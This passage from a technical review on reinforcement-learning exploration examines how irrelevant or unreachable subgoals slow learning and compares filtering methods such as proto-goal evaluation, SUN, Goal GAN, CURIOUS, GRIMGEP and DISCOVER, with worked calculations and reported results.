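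In another test, on Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers reset every option to random behaviour, kept the predictive model, and trained the agent only to reach the key. Options on the route to the key improved while the irrelevant ones stayed poor, which suggests that the agent spent little practice on them. But the model had already learned what leads where, and the test doesn't count the samples that took. People had also chosen the goals and ordered them by difficulty. An agent whose generator keeps adding spurious subgoals would have a harder problem, and AgentOWL's computation still grows with the number of goals.

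### Options that pull the agent back

Options can also slow learning by changing where random exploration takes the agent. This happened with the doorway options that Jong and colleagues made available everywhere from the start. With four ordinary moves and four options, a random choice is an option half the time. The agent needs at least five ordinary moves in a row to get from a doorway to the reward, and the chance of choosing five in a row is 1 in 32, before considering whether they go in the right direction. With 20 such options, the chance would be 1 in 7,776.

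*Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* (Solway, Diuk and colleagues, 2014) tested two agents in a similar grid of rooms. One had options for reaching the doorways, and the other had options for reaching certain corners, which are poorer subgoals. Compared with an agent without options, the doorway agent learned much faster and the corner agent much more slowly. This direct test of subgoals is the clearest evidence that irrelevant ones can be worse than none.

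They also calculated how many attempts an agent would typically need to find the solution to a randomly chosen task or subtask in this grid. This number depended on how they divided the grid into regions, which determined the subgoals. The agent would need 685 attempts with the grid divided at the doorways, and 65,947, almost a hundred times as many, with the worst of the four divisions they compared.

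Doorway options helped in one study and did harm in the other, and neither study isolates the reason. The layouts and learning methods differed, and the places where each option could start may have differed too. People supplied the subgoals in both studies, so the results show how bad subgoals affect learning but not how often a generator would produce them.

Jong and colleagues also tried a standard remedy for poor exploration. They set the agent's initial estimate of every action's value to the highest possible value, so that each try lowers the estimate and the agent moves on to a less familiar action. The options then neither helped nor hurt. Even with an extra option that led straight to the reward, the agent learned no faster, because it still had to try every alternative often enough to learn that the alternative was worse.

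Replacing ordinary moves with options worked better than adding options to them. One agent could use only options when it was outside the room with the reward, and only ordinary moves when it was inside. It learned very quickly because it had to consider far fewer positions than the 104 in the grid. To set this up, the researchers had to know which room contained the reward.

Another experiment suggests that some earlier studies overstated the benefit of subgoals. Researchers often added options midway through training and taught them by replaying stored experience. When Jong and colleagues replayed the same experience without adding options, the agent improved just as much.

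### Goals that share one network

When one network serves every goal, training on a spurious goal also changes how the agent behaves when it pursues a useful one. Let g₁ be the gradient of the error on the spurious goal, g₂ the gradient of the error on the useful goal, and η the learning rate. One small training step on the spurious goal changes the error on the useful goal by about

−η g₁ · g₂.

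Performance on the useful goal improves if the two gradients point in similar directions and gets worse if they point in opposing directions, in which case v is negative. An agent that learns to walk around a room to reach an empty corner may well find it easier to reach the key, while one that trains on random pictures learns less that it can reuse.

There is little direct evidence of how much spurious goals interfere in this way. The failure with 50,000 goals in ScienceWorld is the nearest example, but crowded memory is enough to explain it. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a more relevant experiment in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*. They studied single-goal contrastive learning, in which the agent always pursues the same distant goal. The agent learns a vector for each state and moves towards states whose vectors resemble the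 goal's. At first, almost every state's vector does. As the agent visits places without finding the goal, their vectors become less similar to the goal's, so the agent moves on.

In a grid of four rooms, one agent pursued a fixed imaginary goal, a random vector that matched no state. Another agent received a new random vector at the start of every episode. With the fixed goal, the rooms the agent visited gradually stopped looking like the goal to it, and it explored the whole grid. With changing goals, this process did not finish, and the agent often got stuck in small regions that still looked slightly promising. So changing the goals can disrupt what an agent learns about places it has already ruled out. But every goal in the experiment was impossible to reach, and the vectors were stored in a table, so the experiment doesn't measure how many extra samples an agent with a neural network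 needs when spurious goals are added to useful ones.

Keeping everything separate is a solution that requires many more samples. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the researchers replaced the vectors with a separate number for every pair of states, so learning about one pair no longer affected another. The agent then needed about 100 times as many samples.

### The price of learning about every state

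Theoretical work gives a cleaner estimate of how many samples an agent needs to explore without knowing the task. In reward-free exploration, the agent first collects data without any reward. It then receives a reward function and must find a good policy using only that data. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) proved the first nearly tight bounds for this problem in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*.

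Their method in effect makes every state a subgoal. For each state and each time step in the episode, it creates a reward for being in that state at that time and trains policies to collect it. Every target gets the same number of training episodes, including those the agent can hardly ever reach. The agent then collects data with policies drawn evenly from the whole set. According to the analysis, the method can neglect states that no policy reaches with more than a tiny probability, because they can contribute almost nothing to the total reward.

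Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode, and ε the permitted shortfall in total reward. The method needs about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors and smaller terms. Later work reduced H⁵ to H⁴ and then to H³. Ridel and Cohen (2026) proved in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* that H³ is the best possible when the environment's rules may change from one time step to the next. The table gives the leading terms for that setting.

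| What the agent prepares for | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| One task | H³SA/ε² |
| Any task from a limited list fixed in advance | H³SA/ε² |
| Any task at all | H³S²A/ε² |

Preparing for every possible task thus increases the number of samples needed by an extra factor of S, which is 100 in a grid with 100 states. This factor is not due to the size of H. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020), one of the refinements, gives a lower bound that also grows with S² but does not increase with H.

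A television makes this worse if the agent treats every picture as part of the state. In the 100-cell grid, the pictures raise the number of states about a hundredfold, so the bound for any task rises about ten thousandfold. An agent that recognised the pictures as irrelevant would avoid this increase.

The middle row of the table applies to an agent with a sparse reward that knows only that its task is to reach some state. There are then S possible tasks, one for each state, which is few enough to count as a limited list. In principle, the agent can therefore avoid the extra factor without knowing which state matters.

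The saving is hard to obtain in practice. Ridel and Cohen's bound for a limited list has a second term, H⁴S²A/ε, so the agent gets the full saving only when ε is below about 1/(HS). With 100 states and 50 steps per episode, that is 1/5,000. At ε = 0.1, their bound for the list is about five times the bound for any task. Their method is still a large improvement on an earlier one, whose second term was H⁶S⁴A⁴/ε.

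The number of samples needed also depends on the diversity objective. One natural objective is to maximise the entropy of a policy's state visits, which spreads them as evenly as possible. Jin and colleagues calculated that an existing method of this kind needs a number of samples that grows with S⁵. An exact solution would cover the states well, but the method finds only an approximate one, and getting close enough takes many samples. All these bounds apply to agents that can store the environment in a table, so they don't predict how many samples a particular network or subgoal generator would need.

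### Irrelevant features in novelty search

Adding irrelevant information to the description of a behaviour can make a search for new behaviours much slower. Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011) measured this in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*. Novelty search is an evolutionary method that keeps a population of candidate solutions and selects those whose behaviour is farthest, on average, from the most similar behaviours it has seen, regardless of how well they do at the task. The study tested a diversity objective, not subgoals, but a subgoal generator that looks for novel states has the same difficulty with irrelevant features.

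Each candidate was a set of four points on a 100 × 100 grid, and the task was to move the first point to the far corner. The other three points were irrelevant. When novelty depended only on the first point, the search took 63,440 evaluations on average. When it depended on three points, 21 of 70 runs failed within two million evaluations, and with all four points 29 failed. Those failures alone put the average for four points above 828,000 evaluations, at least 13 times the average for one point.

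That is a large increase in samples, though far smaller than the growth in the number of possible behaviours, from 10⁴ to 10¹⁶. Searching for new combinations also moves the relevant point, so probably much of the effort is not wasted.

Reducing the set of behaviours by treating different positions as the same helped only when the differences were irrelevant to reaching the goal. The grid is symmetrical about the diagonal from the start to the goal, so the researchers treated mirror-image positions as the same, and the number of evaluations fell from 63,440 to 27,427. They then did the same across the other diagonal, which makes the set of behaviours just as small but treats positions near the goal like positions near the start, and only 6 of 70 runs succeeded.

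Kistemaker and Whiteson tested robots in simulated mazes, describing each robot's behaviour either by its final position or by eight positions along its path. The shorter description worked better in a medium maze, made no significant difference in a hard one, and did substantially worse in a star-shaped one. In the hard maze, the earlier positions were closely related to the final one, so they added little information. The star maze has many narrow corridors where robots got stuck, and the full path may have been informative there, but Kistemaker and Whiteson find the result puzzling. An apparently redundant feature can sometimes help, so it is risky to remove one on intuition alone.

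### Exploration bonuses on Atari

An older benchmark shows that a novelty bonus can do more harm than good even without a television. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) added several bonuses to the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, and trained every agent for 200 million frames. Earlier comparisons had often used different algorithms and amounts of training. The agent without a bonus used ε-greedy exploration, which means it occasionally took a random action.

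Bonuses clearly helped in Montezuma's Revenge, the game on which the researchers had tuned them. Pseudocounts scored about 5,000 points there, matching newer bonuses. In the other five games known for difficult exploration, the bonuses did no better than ε-greedy exploration, and in Gravitar ε-greedy did much better.

In easier games, the bonuses generally hurt performance. Pseudocounts did worse than ε-greedy exploration in all of these games except Seaquest, while RND and inverse dynamics curiosity only matched ε-greedy. Because the agent maximises the sum of the task reward and the bonus, the bonus can draw it away from task reward it could already find.

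The benchmark is now mainly of historical interest because its agents are old and the researchers left out techniques that had been important to RND's original results. It also doesn't test subgoals directly, since none of the agents set any. Its method is still useful because it changes only the bonus, which most comparisons of complete systems do not do.

### A noisy television and a small loss

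Heavy distraction does not always reduce performance much. Bastankhah and colleagues compared their single-goal learner with an agent combining RND with PPO, a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Both had to cross a four-room maze from the top-left corner to the bottom-right. In the noisy version, the bottom-left room added a random number that the agent could not influence to the state at every step. Training lasted 300,000 steps, and the results are averages over at least five runs.

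| Measure | Single-goal learner | PPO with RND |
|---|---|---|
| Success without noise | 98% | 90% |
| Fall in success with noise | about 8% | about 11% |
| Share of grid cells visited without noise | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Share of grid cells visited with noise | 0.36 | 0.91 |

The RND agent spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in the noisy room as the single-goal learner did, even after it had found the goal. But the noise reduced its success rate by only about three percentage points more than it reduced the single-goal learner's, which is a small difference given how few runs there were.

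Several things may explain this. An agent that is distracted four times as often does not necessarily need four times as many steps. If one agent wastes 10% of its steps and another wastes 40%, the waste formula gives totals of 1.11n and 1.67n, so the second needs only 1.5 times as many. The maze is also small enough that an agent can waste many steps and still learn the route within 300,000, and final success does not measure how quickly it learned. In the usual four-room layout, the noisy room is on one of the two routes to the goal, so some of the time spent there can still bring the agent closer to the goal.

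The coverage figures can mislead. The researchers divided the maze into 121 cells without noise and 371 with it, because they counted each position in the noisy room separately for different values of the random number. An agent that stays in the room will see many of those values without doing anything new. When the noise was added, the RND agent's coverage rose from 0.82 to 0.91, although its success fell. Anyone judging the agent by the diversity of the states it visited would wrongly conclude that the television had improved its exploration.

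In a second test, the agent could control the extra dimension but didn't need to, since the start and the goal were both at zero. The RND agent visited 65% of the 1,331 cells, and the single-goal learner visited 40%. The RND agent therefore explored more irrelevant states, but without success rates for this test, we can't tell how the extra exploration affected learning.

Neither agent chose among subgoals, so the comparison tests a novelty bonus, not a subgoal generator. An agent with a bonus still responds to the task reward at every step, and in this experiment the task reward had twice the bonus's weight. An agent committed to a spurious subgoal may ignore the task until the attempt ends, so the loss could be larger. The two agents also used different learning algorithms, which could account for some of the difference between them.

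## Filtering out subgoals the agent cannot reach or control

Practicing bad subgoals can make learning take many times longer, so it makes sense to discard them early. The agent has to do this from its own experience, because nobody tells it which rooms it can enter or which events it can cause. It can compare what happens when it seeks an event with what happens when it avoids it, estimate how soon it would reach a goal, or keep a record of its attempts. Each of these methods removes some spurious subgoals, but they have trouble with a television that changes only when the agent presses a button.

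### Seeking and avoiding the same event

The proto-goal evaluator, a pruning system from Bagaria and colleagues, first drops every candidate event the agent has never observed. In the grid world, this step alone removes the sealed room.

For each remaining event g, the evaluator imagines two agents. The seeker receives a reward of 1 when g happens, and the avoider receives −1. V_seek(s, g) is the discounted reward the seeker can expect from state s, and V_avoid(s, g) is the same for the avoider. The discount is 0.95 per step. V_seek is therefore 1 if the seeker can cause g immediately, about 0.6 if it has to wait ten steps, and lower if it might fail. The event stays on the list if it passes two tests:

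- Reachability: the highest V_seek(s, g) among the sampled states is above 0.5.
- Controllability: the average of V_seek(s, g) + V_avoid(s, g) over the sampled states is at least 0.1.

V_avoid is never positive, so the sum measures how much more g happens when the agent seeks it than when it avoids it. For example, if a television shows one of 100 pictures at random at every step, any particular picture has a 1% chance per step, and the seeker's value is 0.01/(1 − 0.95 × 0.99), or about 0.17. The avoider can do nothing to prevent the picture, so its value is −0.17 and the sum is zero, which means the picture is uncontrollable.

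The reachability test uses the best state, and the seeker can get the key in one step from an adjacent cell, so the key passes easily. The test therefore measures how reliably the agent can cause an event from a good starting point, not whether it can reach that point from its current state. The controllability test uses an average, so there is a small risk that it rejects useful goals. If all the sampled states were more than about 45 steps from the key, the average would fall below 0.1 and the evaluator would discard the key as uncontrollable.

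Because there are thousands of candidates, the calculation has to use little compute. The evaluator compresses each observation into 32 random features, fits simple linear estimates to a batch of 1,024 stored transitions, and repeats this about ten times a minute. If the batch contains no example of an event, the event passes the filter by default.

Bagaria and colleagues checked the controllability test on three small problems where they knew the right answers. One had a passenger's destination that never changes during an episode, another had a clock that always counts upwards, and the third had pixels that flicker at random. The test classified the events correctly and became more accurate with more data. The agent's actions had no effect on the flickering pixels, so the experiment covered the ordinary noisy TV but not one the agent can change by pressing a button.

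After pruning, the evaluator draws goals with probability proportional to

u(g) = R(g) + 1/√N(g),

where R(g) is the average task reward on the transitions that achieved g and N(g) is the number of times the agent has achieved it. An event with 100 achievements and no reward has a weight of 0.1. An event that always brings a reward of 1 has a weight of 1.5 after four achievements and never falls below 1, so goals linked to the task keep their place after the novelty has gone.

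To choose a goal, the agent draws five by novelty and pursues the one it estimates it is most likely to reach soon from its current state. At first this preference for nearby goals always hurt performance, probably because it favoured easy ones. It helped only once the researchers sorted goals into five groups by how long they usually take to reach, and had the agent pick a group at random before choosing a goal within it.

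### Taxi, MiniHack and Baba Is You

The smallest test was a version of the taxi task that gave a reward only for delivering the passenger to the right place. There were 34 candidate subgoals: 25 taxi positions, five passenger positions and four possible destinations. The plausible goals at first involved moving the taxi and later also included moving the passenger. The evaluator always rejected the destinations because the agent could not control them. Over 20 runs, the agent learned the task faster and more reliably than an ordinary learner that explored by occasionally taking random actions.

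Little of that gain can come from pruning destinations. If the agent had drawn evenly from all 34 candidates, only 12% of its picks would have been destinations, which by the waste formula would have added about 13% more steps. Unlike the ordinary learner, the agent also had subgoals and updated its estimates for every one of them after each step.

MiniHack offers far more candidates, since any word in the game's messages can be a goal. The agent had to push boulders into a river to make a bridge. One version needed one boulder and had varying numbers of monsters, and another needed two boulders and had deadly lava. The agent with proto-goals outperformed R2D2, the learner it was built on, in every version. It discovered sensible goals such as "water", and then a combination of "boulder" and "water". The word "water" also appears when the player falls into the river and sinks, so an agent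 can achieve that goal by drowning, and both ways are reachable and controllable.

Baba Is You is a puzzle game where the player changes the rules by pushing word blocks into place. In the test level, the agent had to complete a rule that defined how to win, and then touch the right object. R2D2 never found the reward, so the comparison used Agent57, a stronger learner that adds a novelty bonus and a memory of the current episode. The agent with proto-goals learned to solve the level within 200 million frames. Agent57 made no progress in that time with any of the nine settings tried, but it could solve the level with the best setting when trained for up to a billion frames. The agent with proto-goals therefore learned faster, though this result is based on only three runs per agent.

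Agent57 also needed less help than the method of Bagaria and colleagues. For Baba Is You, they supplied one candidate subgoal for each object at each grid position, and for MiniHack they chose the text messages as the relevant information. Listing only the sheep and the word blocks already excludes a distraction such as a television. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge this difference and leave learning the candidate list to future work.

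The best evidence for the filter comes from the combined goals. Once the agent succeeds at two goals more than 60% of the time, it adds their combination to its list of goals. Most combinations are impossible, such as having the sheep in two places at once, but all of them are new. Without the plausibility tests, these impossible combinations dominated the agent's goals and kept it from improving. Bagaria and colleagues report no figures for this, but it is the over-representation that selection by rarity should produce.

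### Multiplying reachability by rarity

SUN, the selection rule from Yang and colleagues, does not need a separate pruning step. Its score for goal g from state s is

SUN(g | s) = V(s, g) / N(g),

where N(g) is the number of visits to g and V(s, g) is the expected value of γ^τ, with τ the number of steps the agent takes to reach g. In their experiments γ is 0.99, so V is 1 if the agent is already at the goal, about 0.90 if it is ten steps away and about 0.61 if it is 50 steps away. If the agent can never arrive, τ is infinite and V is zero. The score is then zero however rare the goal is.

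An additive score, V(s, g) + β/N(g), lacks this property. The table compares the two rules for three cells, with β = 1. The unreachable cell is in a room that the agent sometimes starts in but can't enter now. The later columns assume all counts have grown tenfold.

| Cell | Visits early | SUN early | Additive early | SUN later | Additive later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, 10 steps away | 20 | 0.045 | 0.95 | 0.0045 | 0.91 |
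| Rare, 50 steps away | 5 | 0.121 | 0.81 | 0.0121 | 0.63 |
| Unreachable | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.10 |

SUN picks the rare but reachable cell both times. The additive score picks the unreachable cell early on and the familiar one later, because the novelty term shrinks while V stays the same. A different β would only change when the switch happens. With the early counts, no value of β selects the rare reachable cell, because the familiar cell scores highest when β is below about 0.95 and the unreachable cell scores highest when it is above.

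Yang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory. They prove that, in a small environment, an additive rule selects one of the most uncertain goals if the novelty term has a weight of 2/ε, where ε is the target accuracy. With a weight this large, reachability decides only between goals of nearly equal novelty, so a separate filter has to remove the unreachable ones. In large environments, there is no obvious ε from which to calculate the weight. Their own experiments suggest that the weight is hard to choose, since they ran DISCOVER, which uses an additive score, with a weight of 10 in the grid worlds and classic control problems and 1 in the mazes and robot tasks.

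The product also trades off distance against rarity, at a rate set by the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a goal with half as many visits as the agent's current state is worth pursuing if it is less than about 69 steps away. Because the episodes in these tests are short, an exact SUN score would mostly remove unreachable goals and rank the rest by rarity.

The agent has to learn V, and early estimates can be wrong, so SUN keeps checking the goal it chose. If the goal's estimated value falls below its value at selection, the agent abandons the goal and draws new candidates. This is useful in worlds with traps, such as FourRoomStuck.

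### How much of the environment SUN covers

The main experiments used 13 environments and 20 random seeds, with no task reward. The score in the table is the share of the goal space the agent had covered, averaged over training, so covering more of the space or covering it sooner raises the score. The first row shows the mean score for the middle half of all runs.

| Environment | SUN | Additive version | AdaGoal | DISCOVER | Random actions |
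|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 0.860 | 0.841 | 0.787 | 0.742 | 0.402 |
| ThreeRoom | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| MountainCar | 0.645 | 0.646 | 0.481 | 0.366 | 0.129 |
| LunarLander | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.413 | 0.389 | 0.186 |
| Harder ant maze | 0.323 | 0.091 | 0.186 | 0.247 | 0.047 |
| Pushing a cube | 0.924 | 0.905 | 0.879 | 0.932 | 0.541 |

SUN clearly outperformed AdaGoal and DISCOVER overall, although pushing a cube was an exception. SUN and the additive version scored similarly in most environments, but the additive version failed in some runs of the hardest mazes. This fits the argument that a fixed weight works in some environments and not in others.

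Coverage is least informative in the worlds designed to test unreachable goals. Every method, including random actions, covered almost all of ThreeRoom because the agent sometimes starts in each room. A measure of how evenly the agent spread its visits separates the methods slightly better. SUN scored 0.944, DISCOVER 0.920 and AdaGoal 0.901, but random actions scored 0.942. The evidence that SUN filters goals comes from the goals it selected, where the reachability factor cut the rate of unreachable picks about eightfold compared with novelty alone.

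The comparison also used a version of DISCOVER without the term that directs it towards the task's goal, and a version of AdaGoal without its distance limit. The results therefore show that SUN explores quickly, but not that it would solve a sparse-reward task before the full DISCOVER. The researchers tuned only SUN's counting radius, though this alone is unlikely to explain the large gaps in MountainCar and LunarLander.

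SUN estimates N(g) by counting the stored states within a fixed distance of g, which works poorly with images. As the number of dimensions grows, that neighbourhood takes up a rapidly shrinking share of the space. Halving the radius divides its volume by 4 in two dimensions and by 256 in eight. With images, this leads to the nearly uniform counts that Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Dividing every V by the same count ranks goals by reachability alone, which favours the state the agent is already in.

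### Goals of intermediate difficulty

Reachability can also be estimated from the agent's record of successes. In *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2018) keep a goal for further practice if the agent reaches it in between 10% and 90% of attempts. Below 10%, the agent sees too few successes to learn from, and above 90% it has little left to learn. Their method, Goal GAN, trains a generator network to produce new goals that resemble the ones in this range. A second network learns to recognise such goals, and its output is used to train the generator. The agent takes two thirds of its goals from the generator and the rest from earlier rounds, so that it doesn't forget how to reach the earlier ones.

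They tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot that had to learn to reach any point, first in an open area and then in a U-shaped maze. Only about 20% of the generated goals fell in the intended difficulty range, but the robot still learned faster than agents that drew goals evenly from the whole space. Those agents wasted many attempts on goals that were impossible or still too hard. A version that trained the generator on every attempted goal, whatever the success rate, did worse, so the difficulty filter contributed to the gain.

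Another experiment made a growing share of the goal space unreachable. The agent was a point that could move only within a narrow strip, which filled 20% of the space in two dimensions and well under 0.1% in six. Training on uniformly sampled goals worked steadily less well as the dimensions increased, while Goal GAN's performance declined much less. An agent rewarded for getting closer to its goal performed perfectly, but only because the best route was always a straight line.

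The filter discards difficult goals along with impossible ones while the agent rarely reaches the difficult ones. If the agent brings the key to the door in 1% of its attempts, that goal falls below the 10% threshold, just as reaching the sealed room does. The method relies on practice at easier goals to raise the success rate above the threshold. Florensa and colleagues also assume that if the agent can reach a goal at all, some policy reaches it reliably. This is reasonable for moving a robot to a position but false when the outcome depends on luck.

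### Learning progress for each goal

An agent is probably not learning much from a goal if its success rate on that goal stays the same for a long time. This suggests measuring learning progress on goals by the change in success rate rather than the fall in a model's prediction error. *CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2018) does this for groups of goals, called modules. A simulated robot arm had four useful modules: reaching a point, pushing a cube, lifting it to a target, and stacking it on another cube. In the distracting modules, the goal was to push cubes that moved at random and were out of reach.

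In 10% of its episodes, the agent tests itself on a random module. Its competence C at a module is the share of successes in the last 300 such tests, and its learning progress is

LP = C(latest 300 tests) − C(previous 300 tests).

The agent then chooses module i with probability

p(i) = 0.4/M + 0.6 × |LP(i)| / Σ |LP(j)|,

where M is the number of modules. The same probabilities decide which modules it trains on when it replays stored experience.

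Because of the absolute value, the agent returns to a module when its success on that module falls. In one experiment, the researchers shifted the arm's perception of a cube after it had learned to push it. The agent recovered 95% of its performance in 43,000 episodes, compared with 78,000 for an agent that chose modules at random.

For the distracting goals, Colas and colleagues ran the agent ten times each with zero, four and seven distracting modules. An agent choosing at random spends half of its attempts on distractors when there are four, and 64% when there are seven. The researchers expect its learning speed to fall in proportion, which agrees with the waste formula's prediction that learning should take 2.75 times as long with seven distractors. The agent guided by learning progress did better, and its lead over the random agent grew as they added distractors.

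The agent can't ignore the distractors completely, because it has to notice if they become learnable. By the formula above, random selection alone gives them 20% of the picks when there are four distractors and 25% when there are seven, before counting the self-tests. Measuring progress also takes time, since filling both windows for eight modules requires 4,800 self-tests, or about 48,000 episodes. An agent that chose randomly among eight modules learned the useful ones in about 250,000 episodes.

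An agent that chooses subgoals by learning progress wastes less time on the empty corner than one that chooses them by novelty. It practices reaching the corner while its success rate is rising and moves on once the rate levels off, so it loses only the time needed to master one irrelevant goal.

### A television with a button

In another version of the grid world, the television has a button that shows one of 100 pictures at random, and the picture changes only when the agent presses it. The subgoal is one particular picture, and an attempt lasts up to 50 presses. If the agent keeps pressing, it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If it never presses the button, it never succeeds.

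The picture is both reachable and controllable by the definitions used so far, because a policy can get to it and the agent's actions change how likely it is to appear. But the agent has nothing to learn beyond pressing the button. The table shows how each filter measures this subgoal when the agent is standing at the television. The values are calculated and do not come from experiments.

| Filter | Value for one picture | Outcome |
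|---|---|---|
| Goal GAN, success rate | 39% | passes, and keeps passing |
| Proto-goal evaluator, controllability | about 0.17 | passes if most sampled states are nearby |
| Proto-goal evaluator, reachability | about 0.17 | fails, if the batch contains the picture |
| SUN | about 0.5/N | wins while the picture is rare |
| Learning progress, true value | 0 | fails |
| Learning progress, measured over 20 attempts | about 0.12 on average | gets more practice |

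Goal GAN does worst because a 39% success rate is well within the range it accepts, and practice never moves the rate out of that range. The same would be true for a television with anywhere from 23 to 475 pictures.

The proto-goal evaluator does better than the definitions suggest, because its reachability threshold requires reliable and fairly quick success. The picture's value of 0.17 is well below the threshold of 0.5. But if the television has 20 pictures or fewer, each has a value above 0.5 and the threshold no longer excludes them. Rare events can also get past the evaluator. Suppose 2% of the stored steps are presses. A batch of 1,024 transitions then contains about 20 presses, and any given picture is missing from about 81% of batches. When a picture is missing, it passes by default. Rarer pictures pass this way more often, and the novelty term then gives them a high weight.

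Under SUN, the picture's value is about 0.5, the same as a cell 69 steps away, so a picture the agent has seen once ranks above an ordinary cell it has visited a few times. The rule for dropping goals doesn't help, because a failed press leaves the agent as likely to succeed as before. With only 100 pictures, the counts eventually rise and the attraction fades, but it would not fade if the television never repeated a picture.

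### When chance looks like progress

True learning progress on the picture is zero, but the agent can only estimate it. Suppose it compares two windows of 20 attempts, with a success rate of 40% in both. The difference between the two observed rates has a standard deviation of

√(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 20) ≈ 0.155,

and its average size, ignoring the sign, is about 0.12. The agent would therefore see an apparent change of 12 percentage points where nothing had changed.

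That error is tolerable for a single goal but serious when there are 100 such goals. Suppose the agent's success at fetching the key really rose by 30 points. If the agent divides its practice in proportion to apparent progress, the pictures have a total weight of about 12 and the key has 0.3, so the television gets 98% of the practice. Windows of 300 attempts, the length used in CURIOUS, reduce the average error to about 0.03, but the pictures still get 91% of the practice. Even with 20 attempts per window, measuring all 100 pictures takes up to 200,000 presses.

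Pooling the pictures into one goal, "a particular picture on the television", works much better. The same attempts then provide 2,000 trials per window. The apparent change falls to about 0.012, and the television's share of practice falls to about 4%.

Counting only improvements would halve the error, but the agent would no longer notice when it was forgetting something. Newer papers propose other measures. *Subjective functions* points out that progress in competence avoids the noisy prediction errors that images cause, but the agent still has to estimate success from a limited number of attempts. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) suggests measuring success after the agent has had a chance to adapt to each goal, and leaves testing this to future work. Adaptation can't make a random picture more likely to appear, so the true progress would still be zero and the sampling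 error would remain. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) proposes a signal based on how the network's weights change, and tests it on image-classification tasks where the researchers control both difficulty and noise. This comes closer to the source of the problem, though choosing training images is much simpler than choosing subgoals in an environment.

### Grouping the pictures

In *GRIMGEP*, Kovač, Laversanne-Finot and Oudeyer (2020) tested a setup similar to the television with a button. Their 3D environment had three rooms, 14 objects and a television that the agent could switch on. The screen then showed a random photograph from a set of 50,000, and the photograph had a 10% chance of changing at each later step. The agent chose its goals from images it had seen.

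Their filter sorts these images into groups, using features from a network already trained to recognise objects. It estimates learning progress for each group and favours groups where success is rising or falling. The original novelty rule then picks a goal from the chosen group. The table shows the share of goals with the television on and a test score, out of 1, for reaching views of the other objects. Each figure is an average over 15 runs.

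| Novelty rule | TV goals, no filter | TV goals, filter | Score, no filter | Score, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse count | 80% | 10% | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| Skew-Fit, α = −0.25 | 45% | 10% | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Skew-Fit, α = −0.75 | 23% | 15% | 0.37 | 0.54 |

An equal share for each of the 14 objects would be about 7%. Inverse-count selection gave the television 11 times that share. The filter reduced this to about 1.4 times, and the score more than tripled. This is the most direct measurement of over-representation among these studies, and it shows that removing spurious goals can improve what the agent learns. Without the filter, the agents also got worse with further training, because they kept practising impossible pictures and forgot goals they had learned.

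For a fixed list of spurious goals, milder weighting should give them a smaller share, but the milder version of Skew-Fit chose the television almost twice as often as the stronger one. The milder version's results varied widely between runs. The expectation also may not apply here, because the generative model was learning throughout.

Kovač and colleagues also tried choosing groups evenly, without learning progress. The agent still avoided the television, so grouping was enough to stop thousands of pictures from counting as thousands of separate goals. Learning progress made the agent explore more widely. The agent that chose groups evenly spent too much time on a clock near its starting position, while the one guided by learning progress explored the other rooms.

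The grouping depends on a network pretrained on photographs of real objects, so the method suits realistic 3D scenes and not abstract grids. The lit screen also helps because it looks different from the rest of the environment. If the button rearranged ordinary furniture instead, the random outcomes might be grouped with useful goals, and the novelty rule would again favour the random outcomes within each group.

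## Choosing subgoals that bear on the task

The empty far corner passes every test for reachability and controllability. Learning to reach one such corner takes little training, but a large environment contains thousands of them, and an agent that learns to reach each one may never get to the key.

To skip an irrelevant subgoal, such as reaching the corner, the agent has to estimate how relevant each subgoal is to the task, ideally before it receives its first reward. It can base the estimate on what it has learned about distances, on the task's reward, or on a language model's general knowledge. Any of these can also lead the agent to rule out a useful subgoal by mistake, such as getting the key.

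### A sense of direction

*DISCOVER* describes a selection rule for an agent that knows what it has to reach but not how to get there, such as a robot with the coordinates of a maze's exit. In each episode, the agent picks a goal from the states it has already reached, heads for it, and then acts at random until the episode ends. If s₀ is the starting state and g* is the target, it picks the goal g with the highest score:

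α[V(s₀, g) + βσ(s₀, g)] + (1 − α)[V(g, g*) + βσ(g, g*)].

As in MEGA, each step costs 1, so V(x, y) is roughly minus the number of steps from x to y. Six value networks estimate it. V is their average and σ is their standard deviation, which is large where they disagree. The score combines three things:

- Achievability is V(s₀, g), which is high for goals the agent can reach quickly from the start.
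- Novelty is σ(s₀, g), which is high for goals the networks have little data about.
- Relevance is V(g, g*) + βσ(g, g*), which is high for goals that seem close to the target, or that might be.

The last σ made no clear difference in tests, so the researchers replaced it with σ(s₀, g). With β = 1, the score then simplifies to

αV(s₀, g) + (1 − α)V(g, g*) + σ(s₀, g).

Suppose the far corner is 10 steps from the start and 30 from the target, while another cell is also 10 steps from the start but only 15 from the target. With α = 0.15, the corner scores −27 and the other cell −14.25, before novelty is added. The agent will choose the corner only if the networks' disagreement about it exceeds their disagreement about the other cell by more than 12.75 steps. Without the relevance term, the agent would choose whichever cell was more novel, because both are equally achievable.

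The agent adjusts α as it learns, aiming to reach about half of its chosen goals. It raises α to favour easier goals when it fails too often, and lowers α to give relevance more weight when it succeeds too often. In the experiments, α averaged about 0.15 early on and then declined.

The relevance estimate requires no map or reward, but at first the networks must generalise to a target the agent has never seen, because hindsight relabelling trains them on trips between places it has visited. Early in training, the estimated relevance was low everywhere, and it rose only after the agent had found goals nearer the target.

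### Covering a space or following a corridor

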